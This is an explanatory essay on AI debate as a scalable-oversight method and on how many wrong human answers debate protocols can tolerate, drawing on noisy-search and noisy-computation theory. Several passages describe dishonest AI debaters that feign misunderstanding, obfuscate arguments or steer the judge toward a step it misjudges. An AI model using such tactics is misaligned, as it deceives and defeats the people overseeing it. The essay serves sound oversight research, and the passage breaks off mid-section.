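# How many wrong human answers a recursive debate protocol can survive

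## Recursive debate and the questions its human judge answers

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot check themselves. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge, the judge names a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method, which rests on the conjecture that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the conjecture holds, a judge who knows far less than either debater can still tell which of them to reward.

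Debate is meant to address a problem called scalable oversight. A model may write code whose behaviour human raters cannot predict from reading it, and raters cannot reward good work if they cannot tell it from bad. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the general remedy as turning hard problems into easier ones on which human judgement is reliable. Most of the theory of debate is about how to make the problems easier, and it assumes that human judgement on the easier ones is reliable. It matters a good deal how far that assumption can fail before false claims start to win.

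In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues explain the debate game with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge now has to settle only the small question of whether the passport can arrive in time. The full case for either place would include points nobody has mentioned, such as Bali's beaches and Alaska's summers. It is a tree of points and counterpoints far too large to show to anyone, and a debate follows a single path down it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. The best opening move depends on every possible continuation, but one game between two strong players is evidence about it, and an amateur can count the score at the end.

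In recursive debate, the rules force the debaters down such a path. In *Writeup*, a report on experiments at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues found that free-form debates often went badly. The dishonest debater ignored requests to look at one part of the argument, pretended to misunderstand questions, and kept repeating whatever sounded best. So the team made the debaters split each argument into a few sub-claims. The opponent objects, and the next round covers only one disputed objection. This continues until the debaters reach a depth limit or run out of disputes, and the judge's view of the last round settles the whole debate. In one of their examples, a dishonest debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20 (there are 8). Two rounds later, that debater is defending the claim that there are 2 primes from 6 to 10, and a judge who can test five numbers can see that there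 is only one.

The same thing can happen with a large change to software. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the critic says that a function returns a wrong value. The code's author traces the function, and the critic disputes one call to a library. The argument then comes down to which version of the library is running, which a person can look up without understanding the rest.

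Repeatedly splitting a claim in this way produces a *debate tree*, which ends in *leaf questions* small enough for a human to judge directly. If every split yields q sub-claims and there are d levels of splitting, the tree has q^d leaves, so ten sub-claims and six levels make a million. The human answers one of them. Beth Barnes explained in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) that one answer can be enough because, if an able opponent has gone down the tree looking for a flaw and the leaf they reach has none, we can be confident about the tree as a whole.

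### The judge as an oracle

To prove anything about such a game, theorists need a mathematical stand-in for the human. They usually use an oracle, which answers yes or no to a question and whose workings nobody can inspect. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines it as a function from strings of l bits (the question) to a single bit (the answer). The judge in this paper has two parts, a verifier and a *human oracle*. The verifier is a simple mechanical procedure that reads parts of the debate and can consult the oracle when a step calls for judgement. The debaters can consult the oracle too. Their queries represent their ability to predict what a person would say, and take no human time.

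A good protocol must then have two properties, completeness and soundness. It has *completeness* c if an honest defender can get a true claim accepted with probability at least c, whatever the opponent does. It has *soundness* s if an honest critic can keep the probability that a false claim is accepted to at most s, whatever the defender does. c must be above 1/2 and s below it. The dishonest side may have unlimited computing time. For the two protocols described below, c = 1 and s = 0, so the honest side always wins.

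Within this framework the human cannot be wrong, because a claim is defined as true if some long procedure would accept it after consulting the human oracle wherever judgement was needed. If the human would call step 7 sound, then step 7 is sound. An answer can be wrong only by a standard outside the oracle, and there is more than one candidate for that standard.

UK AISI applies the most demanding standard in its sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy), which requires the systematic error of human input to be bounded "with respect to reality". Because human time is expensive, an AI model would imitate the human judges in most debates, and the model's error relative to those judges must also be bounded. A leaf answer can therefore be wrong because the human judge is wrong or because the model imitates the judge inaccurately.

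Barnes mentioned a gentler standard on AXRP: what a human would answer after more thought and with more resources. By this standard, a hurried judge who would reconsider after a week is wrong, but a judge who shares a false belief with every living expert is not. The choice of standard affects how human error can be measured. One reader of UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* asked how anyone could measure a human error rate on questions with no known right answers. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and more time give more accurate answers in some cases, which would give "some purchase" on the rate. This method measures error against the gentler standard, in the hope that it tracks the demanding one.

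The mathematics is indifferent to all this. It needs each leaf question to have one correct answer, fixed before anyone asks, and a wrong answer is a human answer that differs from it. (Papers on search games call such an answer a lie, with no intent implied.)

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accounts for human error in a different setting, where a person questions a single language model and may carry out the checks incorrectly. Its guarantees depend on two rates that must be supplied for each application: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the human makes a mistake in carrying out the check. The debate theorems don't include the second rate.

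### Halving a long computation

A debate is "doubly-efficient" if the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem takes and the judge does far less. The debaters dispute whether a computation of T steps ends in "yes". The computation can be any long procedure in plain language, including one with steps that need judgement. The paper's example is a review of the literature on caffeine and learning, in which somebody has to decide whether each study's methods are clearly flawed.

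Alice defends the claim and Bob disputes it. Alice states the configuration of the computation at its halfway point, meaning everything one would need to know to continue from there. If her claim about the ending is false, then the first or second half contains an error, and Bob says which. They then repeat the exchange on the half Bob named. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so a computation of T steps is reduced to a single step after about log T rounds (logarithms here are to base 2). The verifier checks that step, asking the human oracle at most one question.

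An honest Alice runs the computation once and always states the true midpoint, so every half that Bob could name is correct, and so is the last step. If a dishonest Alice makes a false claim about the whole computation, at least one half must be false whatever midpoint she states, because two correct halves would make a correct whole. An honest Bob reruns the computation to find a false half and names it. Each round halves the stretch containing the error until only a single step remains, where the error can be detected. The debaters' work grows as T log T and the verifier's as S log T, where S is the size of a configuration. The number of oracle questions does not grow.

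### Cross-examination

The debate can reach the same step more directly. Alice writes out all T steps at once, and Bob names one that he says does not follow from what came before. To check it, the verifier reads that step and the few earlier entries it depends on. A correct transcript has no wrong step for Bob to name, but one that ends in a false "yes" must have at least one, which Bob finds by running the computation himself. Because the verifier no longer has to read whole configurations, its work falls to l log T, where l is the length of an oracle question.

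The name comes from the OpenAI experiments, in which Barnes and colleagues let a debater question several copies of the opponent that could not communicate with one another. A debater whose copies contradict each other has visibly failed, so debaters are safe only if they settle every detail of the argument in advance. In the extreme case, the debater writes out the entire transcript before Bob speaks.

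Meeting this requirement takes a lot of work. In the software example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the programmer would have to document how and why every piece works before the critic said anything. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), doubly-efficient debate on a debate tree needs one oracle question, but the debaters spend time on the order of q^d, the full number of leaves, which the paper calls "infeasible in most cases".

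Halving and cross-examination also assume that Bob can find the flaw by redoing Alice's work. Sometimes he can't, because a dishonest debater can split an easy claim into sub-claims so hard that neither side can locate the false one, even when both know there is one. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. Later protocols change the rules for splitting claims to avoid it, but debates still end the same way. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the debaters go down to one leaf, where Alice wins if her answer matches the human oracle's and Bob wins otherwise.

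### Why one wrong answer is enough

Each of these debates ends with one human answer, with no second answer to compare it with. Suppose the claim is false and Bob has correctly led the debate to the step where Alice cheated. If the human judges that step sound, Alice wins. Likewise, a true claim is rejected if Bob leads the human to a correct step and the human judges it flawed. The basic protocol therefore cannot survive even one wrong answer at the decisive leaf. If the human misjudges that leaf with probability p, completeness drops from 1 to 1 − p and soundness error rises from 0 to p.

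High average accuracy is weak protection by itself, because the dishonest debater has a say in which question the human gets. Suppose a sound argument has a million steps and the human would misjudge exactly one. This human is right about 999,999 steps in a million, but a dishonest Bob who knows the human well can challenge the remaining step and win every time. A dishonest Alice is a little more constrained, because the step on which she cheats must also change the outcome. Any step will do that if every step has to be right for the argument to succeed. Arguments with some redundancy, such as a majority vote over many sources, are harder to overturn.

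Brown-Cohen and colleagues end the doubly-efficient paper with this difficulty. They write that human judgement is "fallible in many ways" and ask whether their results extend to an oracle that answers some questions incorrectly. They suggest two versions, one with arbitrary errors on a randomly chosen subset of questions and one with errors on any subset of limited size. Their theorem for a stochastic oracle, whose answers vary randomly when a question is repeated, only partly addresses the problem.

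### How little of a debate the verifier has to read

A judge who has to inspect very little may also have few chances to go wrong, and we now know quite precisely how little is enough. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest total number of bits of the input and debate transcript that a verifier must inspect to reach the right verdict whenever the honest debater plays well. The length of the transcript does not count, and the debaters have unlimited computing power.

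If a circuit (a network of simple logic gates, each with two inputs) can solve a problem, the verifier needs to read at most log(circuit size) + 3 bits. The proof uses cross-examination again. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The verifier reads Bob's pointer, which takes log(circuit size) bits, and then three more bits for Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs. The verifier then checks these three values against the rule for that type of gate.

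The main theorem applies the trick to the judge of any efficient debate, meaning one with a transcript of polynomial length and a judge who runs in polynomial time. The judge's procedure can be expressed as a circuit, so Alice can write out what the judge would compute, gate by gate, and Bob can challenge a single gate. However much the original judge had to read, the new verifier reads only O(log n) bits for an input of n bits, or at most some constant times log n. This covers everything that efficient debate can decide, a class called PSPACE/poly, which is roughly the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and some fixed advice for each input length. The bound is close to the best possible. If a verifier inspects k bits, choosing each based on the ones before, there are fewer than 2^k positions it could ever inspect, so a problem that depends on all n input bits requires inspecting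 at least log n bits.

An input of a million bits takes at least 20 queries. The formula gives 23 for a circuit of a million gates and 43 for one of a trillion, both tiny compared with the size of the debate. The number of queries therefore grows with the complexity of the problem, though very slowly. The paper's own illustration, that such an input takes only around 20 queries whatever the complexity, is somewhat generous.

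But these are bits of a transcript, and few of them, perhaps none, are human judgements in the sense of the previous pages. Most of them make up the pointer, an address that the verifier has to read carefully but doesn't need wisdom to read. The theorem includes no human oracle, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the effect of questions about human values on the query budget as an open problem. The theorem also assumes that the verifier reads every bit correctly. If a dishonest Alice has cheated at one gate and the verifier misreads one bit of Bob's pointer, the verifier checks a different gate, finds no error there, and accepts her claim. Reading only 23 bits saves human time, but a single mistake in any of them can have this effect.

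### Judge-guided halving

An example in which the human gives more than one answer helps show what slack would look like. Suppose an argument has 2^20 (1,048,576) steps, exactly one of which is flawed. In ordinary halving, Bob picks the half at every round. In *judge-guided halving*, the variant used from here on, the human picks it by answering the question "is everything up to step m right?", where m is the midpoint of the stretch still in doubt.

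Suppose the flaw is at step 700,000. The human first judges whether steps 1 to 524,288 are all correct and says yes, so the flaw comes later. The human then says no for the steps up to 786,432 and yes for the steps up to 655,360. Each answer halves the number of steps that could contain the flaw, and after 20 answers one step remains. If none of the 20 is wrong, it is step 700,000. (If nobody knew beforehand that there was a flaw, a 21st question, about the remaining step itself, would settle that.) The 20 answers give the same information as Bob's pointer, because each gives one binary digit of the flaw's address. In cross-examination, a debater with every reason to get the address right supplies those digits, but here the human has to supply them.

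If the human instead gets the second answer wrong and says that everything up to step 786,432 is right, the search moves on to the later steps, which contain no flaw. Every remaining question still covers the flawed step, 700,000, so the correct answer is "no" each time. The human gives that correct answer 18 times, and the search ends at step 786,433, which is sound. One wrong answer out of 20 makes the search fail, just as one wrong answer at a leaf makes a debate fail.

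The mistake can still be detected, though. Eighteen "no"s in a row would be unlikely in an honest search, and the search ends at a correct step even though there is a flaw somewhere. A more careful procedure could notice this, go back and ask again. The extra human answers this requires are the *query overhead*, which mathematicians have studied for decades through a search game. One player thinks of a number from 1 to N, and the other looks for it with yes-or-no questions, which the first player may answer falsely within agreed limits. "Is the number at most m?" is equivalent to "is there a flaw somewhere in the first m steps?", so a strategy that finds the number despite the lies also finds the flaw despite the wrong answers.

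One of the translation's two weaknesses is that most debate protocols do not let the judge choose the branch. In doubly-efficient halving, the critic chooses it. In prover-estimator debate, the prover chooses it, guided by probabilities the opponent assigned to the sub-claims. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the critic draws a sub-claim at random from a calculated distribution. The human in these protocols gives no answers on the way down, so there are none to get wrong or cross-check.

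The questions are also much harder. Halving works because the answer to "is everything up to step m right?" changes only once, from yes to no, as m passes the flaw. Answers to the easier question, "is step m right?", have no such order, so a yes clears one step and leaves a million others in doubt. The search therefore needs the harder question, and the first one requires a person to vouch for 524,288 steps at once, which is the kind of judgement that debate was meant to spare people. Irving and colleagues noticed a similar difficulty with having the judge score individual statements in the middle of a debate, since an amateur can easily see who won a game of Go but may have no idea which moves were mistakes. The debaters could perhaps argue each question in a smaller debate of its own, but then each of the 20 answers would depend on the answer to a leaf question below it. The search-game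 results apply to a judge who can answer questions about whole stretches of an argument with known reliability, and a judge who is reliable on single steps may not be able to do that.

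## Answers that are wrong at random

The easiest unreliable judge to work with is one whose mistakes are random. Under *independent random error*, each answer is wrong with a fixed probability p, independently of all other answers, including earlier answers to the same question. A rater who understands the question but occasionally clicks the wrong button fits this model fairly well. p must be below 1/2, because at 1/2 the answers carry no information (above 1/2, one could reverse them all). A judge who misunderstands a question and gets it wrong every time does not fit the model, and asking that judge again doesn't help.

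### Majority votes

Suppose the judge answers the same question k times, with k odd, and a computer takes the majority. Consider any one sequence of answers in which more than half are wrong. More than half of the factors in its probability are p, and p is smaller than 1 − p, so the probability is at most (p(1 − p))^(k/2). Half of the 2^k possible sequences have a wrong majority, which gives

P(majority wrong) ≤ ½ · (2√(p(1 − p)))^k.

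The quantity in the outer brackets is below 1 whenever p is below 1/2 (it is 0.6 for p = 0.1), so the error falls exponentially as k grows. The bound is loose for small k. For p = 0.1, the exact chance of a wrong majority is 2.8% with three answers, 0.86% with five and 0.03% with eleven.

This means that random error takes few extra answers to correct in a debate that ends at one leaf question. If p = 0.1, taking the majority of five answers at the leaf instead of relying on one cuts the chance of a wrong verdict from 10% to under 1%. A judge who is wrong a quarter of the time has to answer 19 times to get below 1%. The number of answers needed does not depend on the size of the debate tree.

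Judge-guided halving needs more answers, since the judge's own answers determine the path. With p = 0.1, all 20 answers in the search through 2^20 steps are right only 12% of the time. To keep the total chance of failure at 1%, each level can fail at most once in 2,000 times. Eleven answers per level, or 220 in all, are enough for that. With p = 0.25, it takes 39 per level, or 780 in all.

If the first four answers to a question agree, there is little point in collecting seven more. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) analyses a rule that stops early, based on a running probability that the right answer is "yes". With p = 0.1, every "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9 and every "no" divides them by 9, so only the lead of one answer over the other matters. A lead of four means odds of 6,561 to 1. The right answer's lead grows by 0.8 per asking on average, so stopping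 at a lead of four takes about five askings per question, and 20 levels take about 100 answers instead of 220.

### Searching with weights

Both methods settle each level for good before moving to the next, so they ignore the evidence that later answers give about earlier ones, such as the run of 18 "no"s that followed the single mistake in the earlier example. A better search never rules out any step completely. It gives each step a weight, the probability that the flaw is there given the answers so far, and updates the weights after each answer.

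At the start, each of the N = 2^20 steps has weight 1/N. The search asks the judge whether everything is right up to the point that splits the total weight in half. If the judge says no, the search multiplies the weights up to that point by 2(1 − p) and the weights after it by 2p. If the judge says yes, it swaps the two factors. With p = 0.1, the factors are 1.8 and 0.2. The weights still add up to 1, because half of the total grows by 80% and the other half shrinks by 80%.

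In the earlier example the flaw was at step 700,000, and the judge's second answer was wrong. With weights, the first question is the same, and the correct "yes" leaves 90% of the weight on the later half. The second question therefore comes at about step 757,300 instead of 786,432. Suppose the judge again wrongly says yes. The weight on step 700,000 drops to a fifth, and the next three questions come at about steps 886,800, 814,800 and 774,900. The judge correctly says no to all three. These answers move enough weight back to earlier steps that the next question comes at about step 715,800, in a stretch that ordinary halving would have permanently ruled out after the wrong answer.

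The same factors give the total cost. A right answer multiplies the weight on the true position by 1.8, which adds 0.848 to its logarithm. A wrong one multiplies it by 0.2, which subtracts 2.322. The average gain per answer is

0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322 = 0.531.

An answer with error rate p carries 1 − H(p) bits of information, where H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)) is the binary entropy of the error rate. With p = 0.1, that is 0.531 bits. The weight has to grow from 2^−20 to nearly 1, which is 20 doublings, so the search needs about 20/0.531, or 38, answers. With p = 0.25, an answer carries only 0.189 bits and the search needs about 106.

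These figures get the search to the right neighbourhood, and confidence in the exact step costs extra. Burnashev and Zigangirov analysed a search of this kind in 1974, in Russian. Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Sorting Capacity*, give an English proof that it fails with probability at most δ after an expected number of answers no greater than

(log N + log(1/δ) + log((1 − p)/p)) / (1 − H(p)).

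For N = 2^20 and δ = 1%, this comes to 56 answers at p = 0.1 and 150 at p = 0.25. A version with a fixed number of answers is simpler to schedule but needs more of them. The following comparison shows how many answers it takes to find one flaw among 2^20 steps with at most a 1% chance of failure.

| Method | p = 0.1 | p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote at each level, fixed number of answers | 220 | 780 |
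| Stop each level at a sufficient lead (average) | 100 | 280 |
| Weights, fixed number of answers | 83 | 267 |
| Weights, stop when confident (bound on the average) | 56 | 150 |

Little further improvement is possible. Gu and Xu proved that the best possible search needs (1 − δ) log N/(1 − H(p)) answers plus 2 log(1/δ)/((1 − 2p) log((1 − p)/p)), up to a factor that tends to 1 as N grows. The second term is roughly the number of answers needed for two very reliable comparisons. In the flaw search, these would confirm that everything is right through the step before the suspect, but not through the suspect itself. At p = 0.1 and δ = 1%, the two terms add up to about 43.

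Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, found two flaws in a well-known 2008 analysis of the problem. The more serious one was treating the answers in one region of the list as independent. Each answer is independent of the others, but the search uses earlier answers to choose where to ask next, so answers selected by position are no longer independent. Their own method, also based on weights, gives the same leading term, log N/(1 − H(p)).

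### When some questions are harder than others

A fixed p is not very realistic for a person vouching for long stretches of an argument. A judge might easily notice that something has gone wrong by step 900,000 but be close to guessing at step 700,001. Gretta and Price (2023) study searches of this kind in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*. One example is estimating the dose of a substance that kills half of a population, where experiments near the true dose are the least informative. In their model, each question has its own unknown probability of a "no", which never falls along the list. The aim is to find a place where this probability passes a target such as 1/2, give or take ε.

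Their algorithm uses most of its answers on the weight updates described above. It then runs a smaller search among the questions that the first search visited, a guaranteed share of which lie close enough to the crossing. The number of answers it needs is still proportional to log N, with the best possible constant. In their experiments with ε = 0.1 and a list of 10^9 items, it used 2.3 times fewer answers than repeated questioning at each level. Two older algorithms have a better growth rate than plain repetition, but their constants are so large that, by Gretta and Price's estimate, the better of them would beat it only on lists longer than 10^(10^11). Such constants matter when every query requires a blood test or a human judgement.

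With a debate judge, though, this search finds the point where the judge's answers change from mostly "yes" to mostly "no". If the judge tends to notice a flaw only 50,000 steps after it occurs, the search reliably lands 50,000 steps past the flaw.

### Problems without an order to exploit

Search takes few questions because the answers have an order. *Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994) established how the number of extra questions needed to handle random error depends on the task. Any procedure of d questions can survive random error if it repeats each one about log(d/δ) times, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The paper examined which tasks need that extra logarithmic factor. The results below hold up to constant factors for any fixed p. For the threshold task, m is the smaller of K and N − K + 1.

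| Task | Questions without errors | Questions with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Find a position in an ordered list of N | log N | log(N/δ) |
| OR: is at least one of N bits a 1? | N | N log(1/δ) |
| Find the largest of N items by comparisons | N | N log(1/δ) |
| Threshold: are at least K of N bits 1s? | N | N log(m/δ) |
| Parity: is the number of 1s even? | N | N log(N/δ) |
| Sort N items by comparisons | N log N | N log(N/δ) |

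For search, Feige and colleagues use a random walk instead of weights. Before going down a level, the procedure checks that the target lies in the current interval, and it backs up a level if the answers suggest it doesn't. Repeating the questions a few times makes each move go in the right direction at least two thirds of the time. Such a walk covers log N levels in a number of moves proportional to log(N/δ). A wrong turn therefore adds a few moves, and no single level needs a very reliable answer.

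OR corresponds to the question "is any of these N steps flawed?" when the judge can look at only one step at a time. Each step needs about log(1/δ) answers, however many steps there are. The error rate per step doesn't have to be as low as δ/N, even though there are N chances to go wrong, because false alarms are easy to correct. The procedure can ask about a step again until the alarm is confirmed or withdrawn, and false alarms are rare enough that this adds little to the total number of answers. A missed flaw is harder to correct, but if there is only one flaw, only one step is at risk of being missed, so an error rate of δ is low enough.

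A threshold doesn't have this advantage. If exactly K bits are 1s, misreading any one of them can change the answer, so each must have an error rate of around δ/K. Those bits aren't known in advance, so the procedure must read all N bits that accurately. (If K is more than half of N, it can count 0s instead.) Parity is the extreme case, because misreading any single bit always reverses the answer.

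To find the largest item, Feige and colleagues describe a tournament that resembles the NBA basketball playoffs. Teams play one game in the first round, the winners play best of three in the second, then best of five, and so on. The number of teams halves each round while the length of a match grows by only two games, so the total is at most about 3N games. The best team's chance of being knocked out falls quickly from round to round, and the sum over all rounds stays bounded. Multiplying the length of every match by a constant times log(1/δ) brings that sum below δ. The items can be sorted by inserting them one at a time with a noisy search that fails with probability δ/N. Each search takes about log(N/δ) comparisons, which for fixed δ grows no faster than in an error-free search.

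The constants are now known as well. *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions* (2023) shows that computing OR and finding the largest item each take N log(1/δ)/D answers when δ is small, where D = (1 − 2p) log((1 − p)/p). Gu, Li and Xu (2025), in *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold*, prove the corresponding formula for thresholds, with log(m/δ) in place of log(1/δ). For sorting at p = 0.1, Gu and Xu's result gives 2.28 N log N answers. The best earlier bounds put the constant between 1.88 and 6.21.

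With p = 0.1 and δ = 1%, the OR formula gives about 2.6 answers per step, or 2.7 million for an argument of 2^20 steps. A majority vote over the same number of items takes roughly 10 answers per item. The weighted search needs only 56 answers in total, but the judge must be able to assess whole stretches of the argument. A judge who can assess only single steps must either give millions of answers or rely on a critic to say where to look. If the critic is honest, the judge needs to give only five answers.

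Gu and colleagues also explain when the extra logarithm is unavoidable. The *total influence* of a yes-or-no function is the average number of bits in a random input that would each reverse the verdict if flipped alone. If this number grows in proportion to N, the function needs on the order of N log N noisy queries. Parity meets this condition because flipping any of its N bits reverses the verdict. OR does not, because a random input contains many 1s and removing one changes nothing. The condition is not necessary, since a majority vote has a much smaller total influence and still needs on the order of N log N queries. Any function that takes R queries without errors, using a randomized procedure, takes at most on the order of R log R queries with independent random errors.

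### A debate about divided opinion

So far every question has had one correct answer, which the judge sometimes misses. But people often disagree. If three quarters of competent raters say that a study has a clear methodological flaw, it isn't obvious that the other quarter made a mistake. The stochastic-oracle theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues covers this case. Each question has its own probability of a "yes", and each time it is asked, the answer is drawn independently. The debaters have to get this probability right. A claim is true if the long computation, using these random answers, would end in "yes" with probability above 2/3, and false if below 1/3.

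The difficulty is that small errors can add up. Suppose an argument has a million steps, each certain to get a "yes", and the conclusion requires all of them. If the chance of a "yes" drops by one in a million at every step, the chance that all succeed drops from 100% to 37%. No practical sample of human answers could reveal the change at any one step. The theorem therefore applies only to computations that are not too sensitive. A computation M is *K-Lipschitz* at an oracle O if, for every other oracle O′,

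(largest change in M's chance of ending in "yes") < K × (largest change in the chance of a "yes" to any single question).

The first maximum is over inputs to M, and the second is over questions to the oracle. K is about 1 for a computation that picks one question at random and returns the answer, and about a million for the chain of a million steps.

The protocol goes through the computation one step at a time, with a precision set by d = 150K (rounded up):

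1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1. If the step is a question of judgement, this is the share of human answers that would be "yes". An honest Alice estimates it by averaging 192 d² log(100T) predictions of the human answer, where T is the number of steps and the logarithm is natural.
2. Alice and Bob draw the bit together. Each supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two, drop the whole part, and set the bit to 1 if the result is no larger than Alice's probability. As long as one of them is honest, the other cannot steer the draw.
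3. Bob makes his own estimate in the same way as Alice. If the two differ by 1/(2d) or more, he stops the debate.

If Bob never objects, the verdict is the last bit and no human answers anything. If he objects, the verifier takes r = 192 d² log 100 human answers to the disputed question and rejects the claim if their average differs from Alice's figure by 1/(4d) or more. In the caffeine review, Alice might say that 3/4 of raters would call a study flawed. If Bob objects, the verifier asks raters, and Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is less than 1/(4d) away from 3/4.

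An honest debater on either side then wins with probability at least 3/5. Repeating the whole debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict reduces the error to 1%.

The number of human answers depends on K, not on the length of the argument, but even for K = 1 it is about 20 million (d is 150, and r is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605). The verifier needs that many because it must measure a share of opinion to within a fraction of a percentage point. If the argument has a million steps, the debaters must also make about 80 million predictions per step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not try to make these constants small. Replacing the inequality in their proof with Hoeffding's, another standard one, reduces r by a factor of six, to 3.3 million, and their computer-checked version of the theorem uses different constants again. The growth of r with K² is harder to avoid. It means about 2 billion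 answers for K = 10, and the theorem saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of T.

K is lower if the computation asks for each judgement many times and takes the majority, because a small change in the chance of a "yes" then hardly affects the result, provided that chance is not close to 1/2. For a judge with p = 0.1 on every question, enough repetition brings K down to about 2.5 even if every step matters. The debaters can simulate the repetitions, so repeating questions takes no human time. The protocol would still need over 100 million human answers. If the question has one correct answer, a majority of five at the leaf is enough, so the stochastic protocol is worth using only when the disputed quantity really is a share of opinion.

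The Lipschitz condition also shows which errors the theorem doesn't cover. Its right-hand side contains the largest change on any single question. If human answers shift by one percentage point on every question, the verdict of a computation with K = 1 shifts by at most one point, which is a strong guarantee. But suppose people answer a million questions perfectly and one question always wrongly. The largest change is then 1, and the condition only guarantees that the verdict's probability changes by less than K. When K is above 1, this rules out nothing, because probabilities always lie between 0 and 1. A dishonest debater could build the whole case on that one question, and 20 million more raters with the same misconception would confirm the wrong answer.

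### Mistakes at every node

In all of these methods, a computer counts the votes or updates the weights without error. Some recursive schemes have no such reliable part. For example, a person, or a model that imitates one, might judge every node of the tree from the bottom up, deciding each claim from the verdicts on its sub-claims. Mistakes then occur both at the leaves and when verdicts are combined, and redundancy adds more judgements that can be wrong.

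John von Neumann studied this problem in the 1950s, with computers built from unreliable parts in mind. In the tree-shaped version, called a *formula*, each gate combines a few inputs into one output and gives the wrong output with probability ε. Von Neumann's remedy was to compute everything in triplicate and feed the three results into a gate that takes their majority. If each input is independently wrong with probability x, the output is wrong with probability

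f(x) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3x² − 2x³).

The term 3x² − 2x³ is the chance that at least two of three inputs are wrong, and the rest accounts for the gate's own mistakes. Applying f repeatedly shows how the error changes as the tree gets deeper. With ε = 0.1 and perfect leaves, the error levels off at about 15%. With ε = 0.2, it keeps rising towards 50%, and after 20 levels the verdict at the root is right only 53% of the time.

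The change happens at ε = 1/6. For any ε, f(1/2) = 1/2, and the slope of f there is 1.5(1 − 2ε), which equals 1 when ε = 1/6. When ε is smaller, the slope is above 1, and an input slightly better than a coin flip produces an output that is better still. When ε is 1/6 or larger, the slope is at most 1, and every level pulls the verdict closer to a coin flip.

Replacing majority gates with a cleverer design doesn't raise the limit. Hajek and Weller, in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved that formulas of three-input gates can tolerate any error rate below 1/6 but none at or above it. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, found the exact limit for every odd number of inputs. It is again the point where the slope of a majority gate reaches 1, which is 23.3% for five inputs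 and 27.1% for seven. The limit is much lower for two-input gates. Evans and Pippenger (1998) found a limit of (3 − √7)/4, or 8.856%, for one type of two-input gate, and Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, proved that no other type does better in formulas. Working designs may need gates far more reliable than the limit requires. Unger reports that von Neumann's 1956 construction needed an error rate below 0.73% per gate.

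A more general limit applies even if gates can share their results, as in an ordinary circuit. A gate with error rate ε passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2ε)² of the information in a signal, while k inputs can supply at most k times as much information as one. If k(1 − 2ε)² is below 1, the information shrinks at every level. This limits the error rate to at most 1/2 − 1/(2√k), a bound that *Strong Data-Processing Inequalities and their Applications to Reliable Computation* (2024) credits to a 1999 proof by Evans and Schulman. For a tree that splits each claim into ten sub-claims, the limit is about 34%. If the person combining ten verdicts is wrong more often than that, no arrangement of further judgements of the same kind can make a deep tree reliable.

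A computer can get around these limits by tallying the answers of several people who independently judge the same node. With enough people, the effective ε at that node can be made arbitrarily small for any p below 1/2, which keeps the tree below the threshold. A debate avoids most of the problem anyway, because its judge decides one leaf and never has to combine the verdicts above it.

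## A fixed number of wrong answers placed by an adversary

A judge's mistakes may fall on the questions where a dishonest debater argues most persuasively, or where a wrong answer does the most damage, rather than at random. Under *bounded adversarial error*, an adversary chooses which answers are wrong and can react to everything that has happened so far, but can make only a limited number of answers wrong. In the simplest version, the limit is a fixed number k for the whole search. This model is useful even if nobody controls the judge, because a procedure that survives the worst placement of k wrong answers also survives every other placement. This guarantee is certain, while the methods for random error always leave some chance of failure.

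Mathematicians call the number-guessing game with lies the *Rényi–Ulam game*. According to the website Theorem of the Day, Alfréd Rényi devised it in 1961 and Stanisław Ulam popularised it in the 1970s. *Probabilistic Variants of Rényi-Ulam Game and Many-Valued Logic* (Marini and Montagna, 2005) quotes Ulam's autobiography, where he asks how many questions it would take to find a number between one and a million if "one were allowed to lie once or twice". Each part of the game has a counterpart in judge-guided halving.

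| Rényi–Ulam game | Judge-guided halving |
|---|---|
| A hidden number from 1 to n | The position of the flaw among n steps |
| The questioner | The procedure that decides what to ask next |
| The responder | The human judge, with an adversary choosing the mistakes |
| "Is the number at most m?" | "Is the flaw in the first m steps?" |
| At most k lies | At most k wrong answers in the whole search |
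| The questioner is certain of the number | The procedure has located the flaw |

The questioner knows k, but not whether the responder will use all the lies or when.

### Counting the possible answers

A counting argument gives a lower bound on the number of questions the game takes. Suppose the questioner plans q questions, each of which may depend on the earlier answers. The hidden number and the choice of which answers are lies together determine every answer. There are 1 + q + C(q,2) + … + C(q,k) ways to place at most k lies, where C(q,i) is the number of ways to choose i answers out of q.

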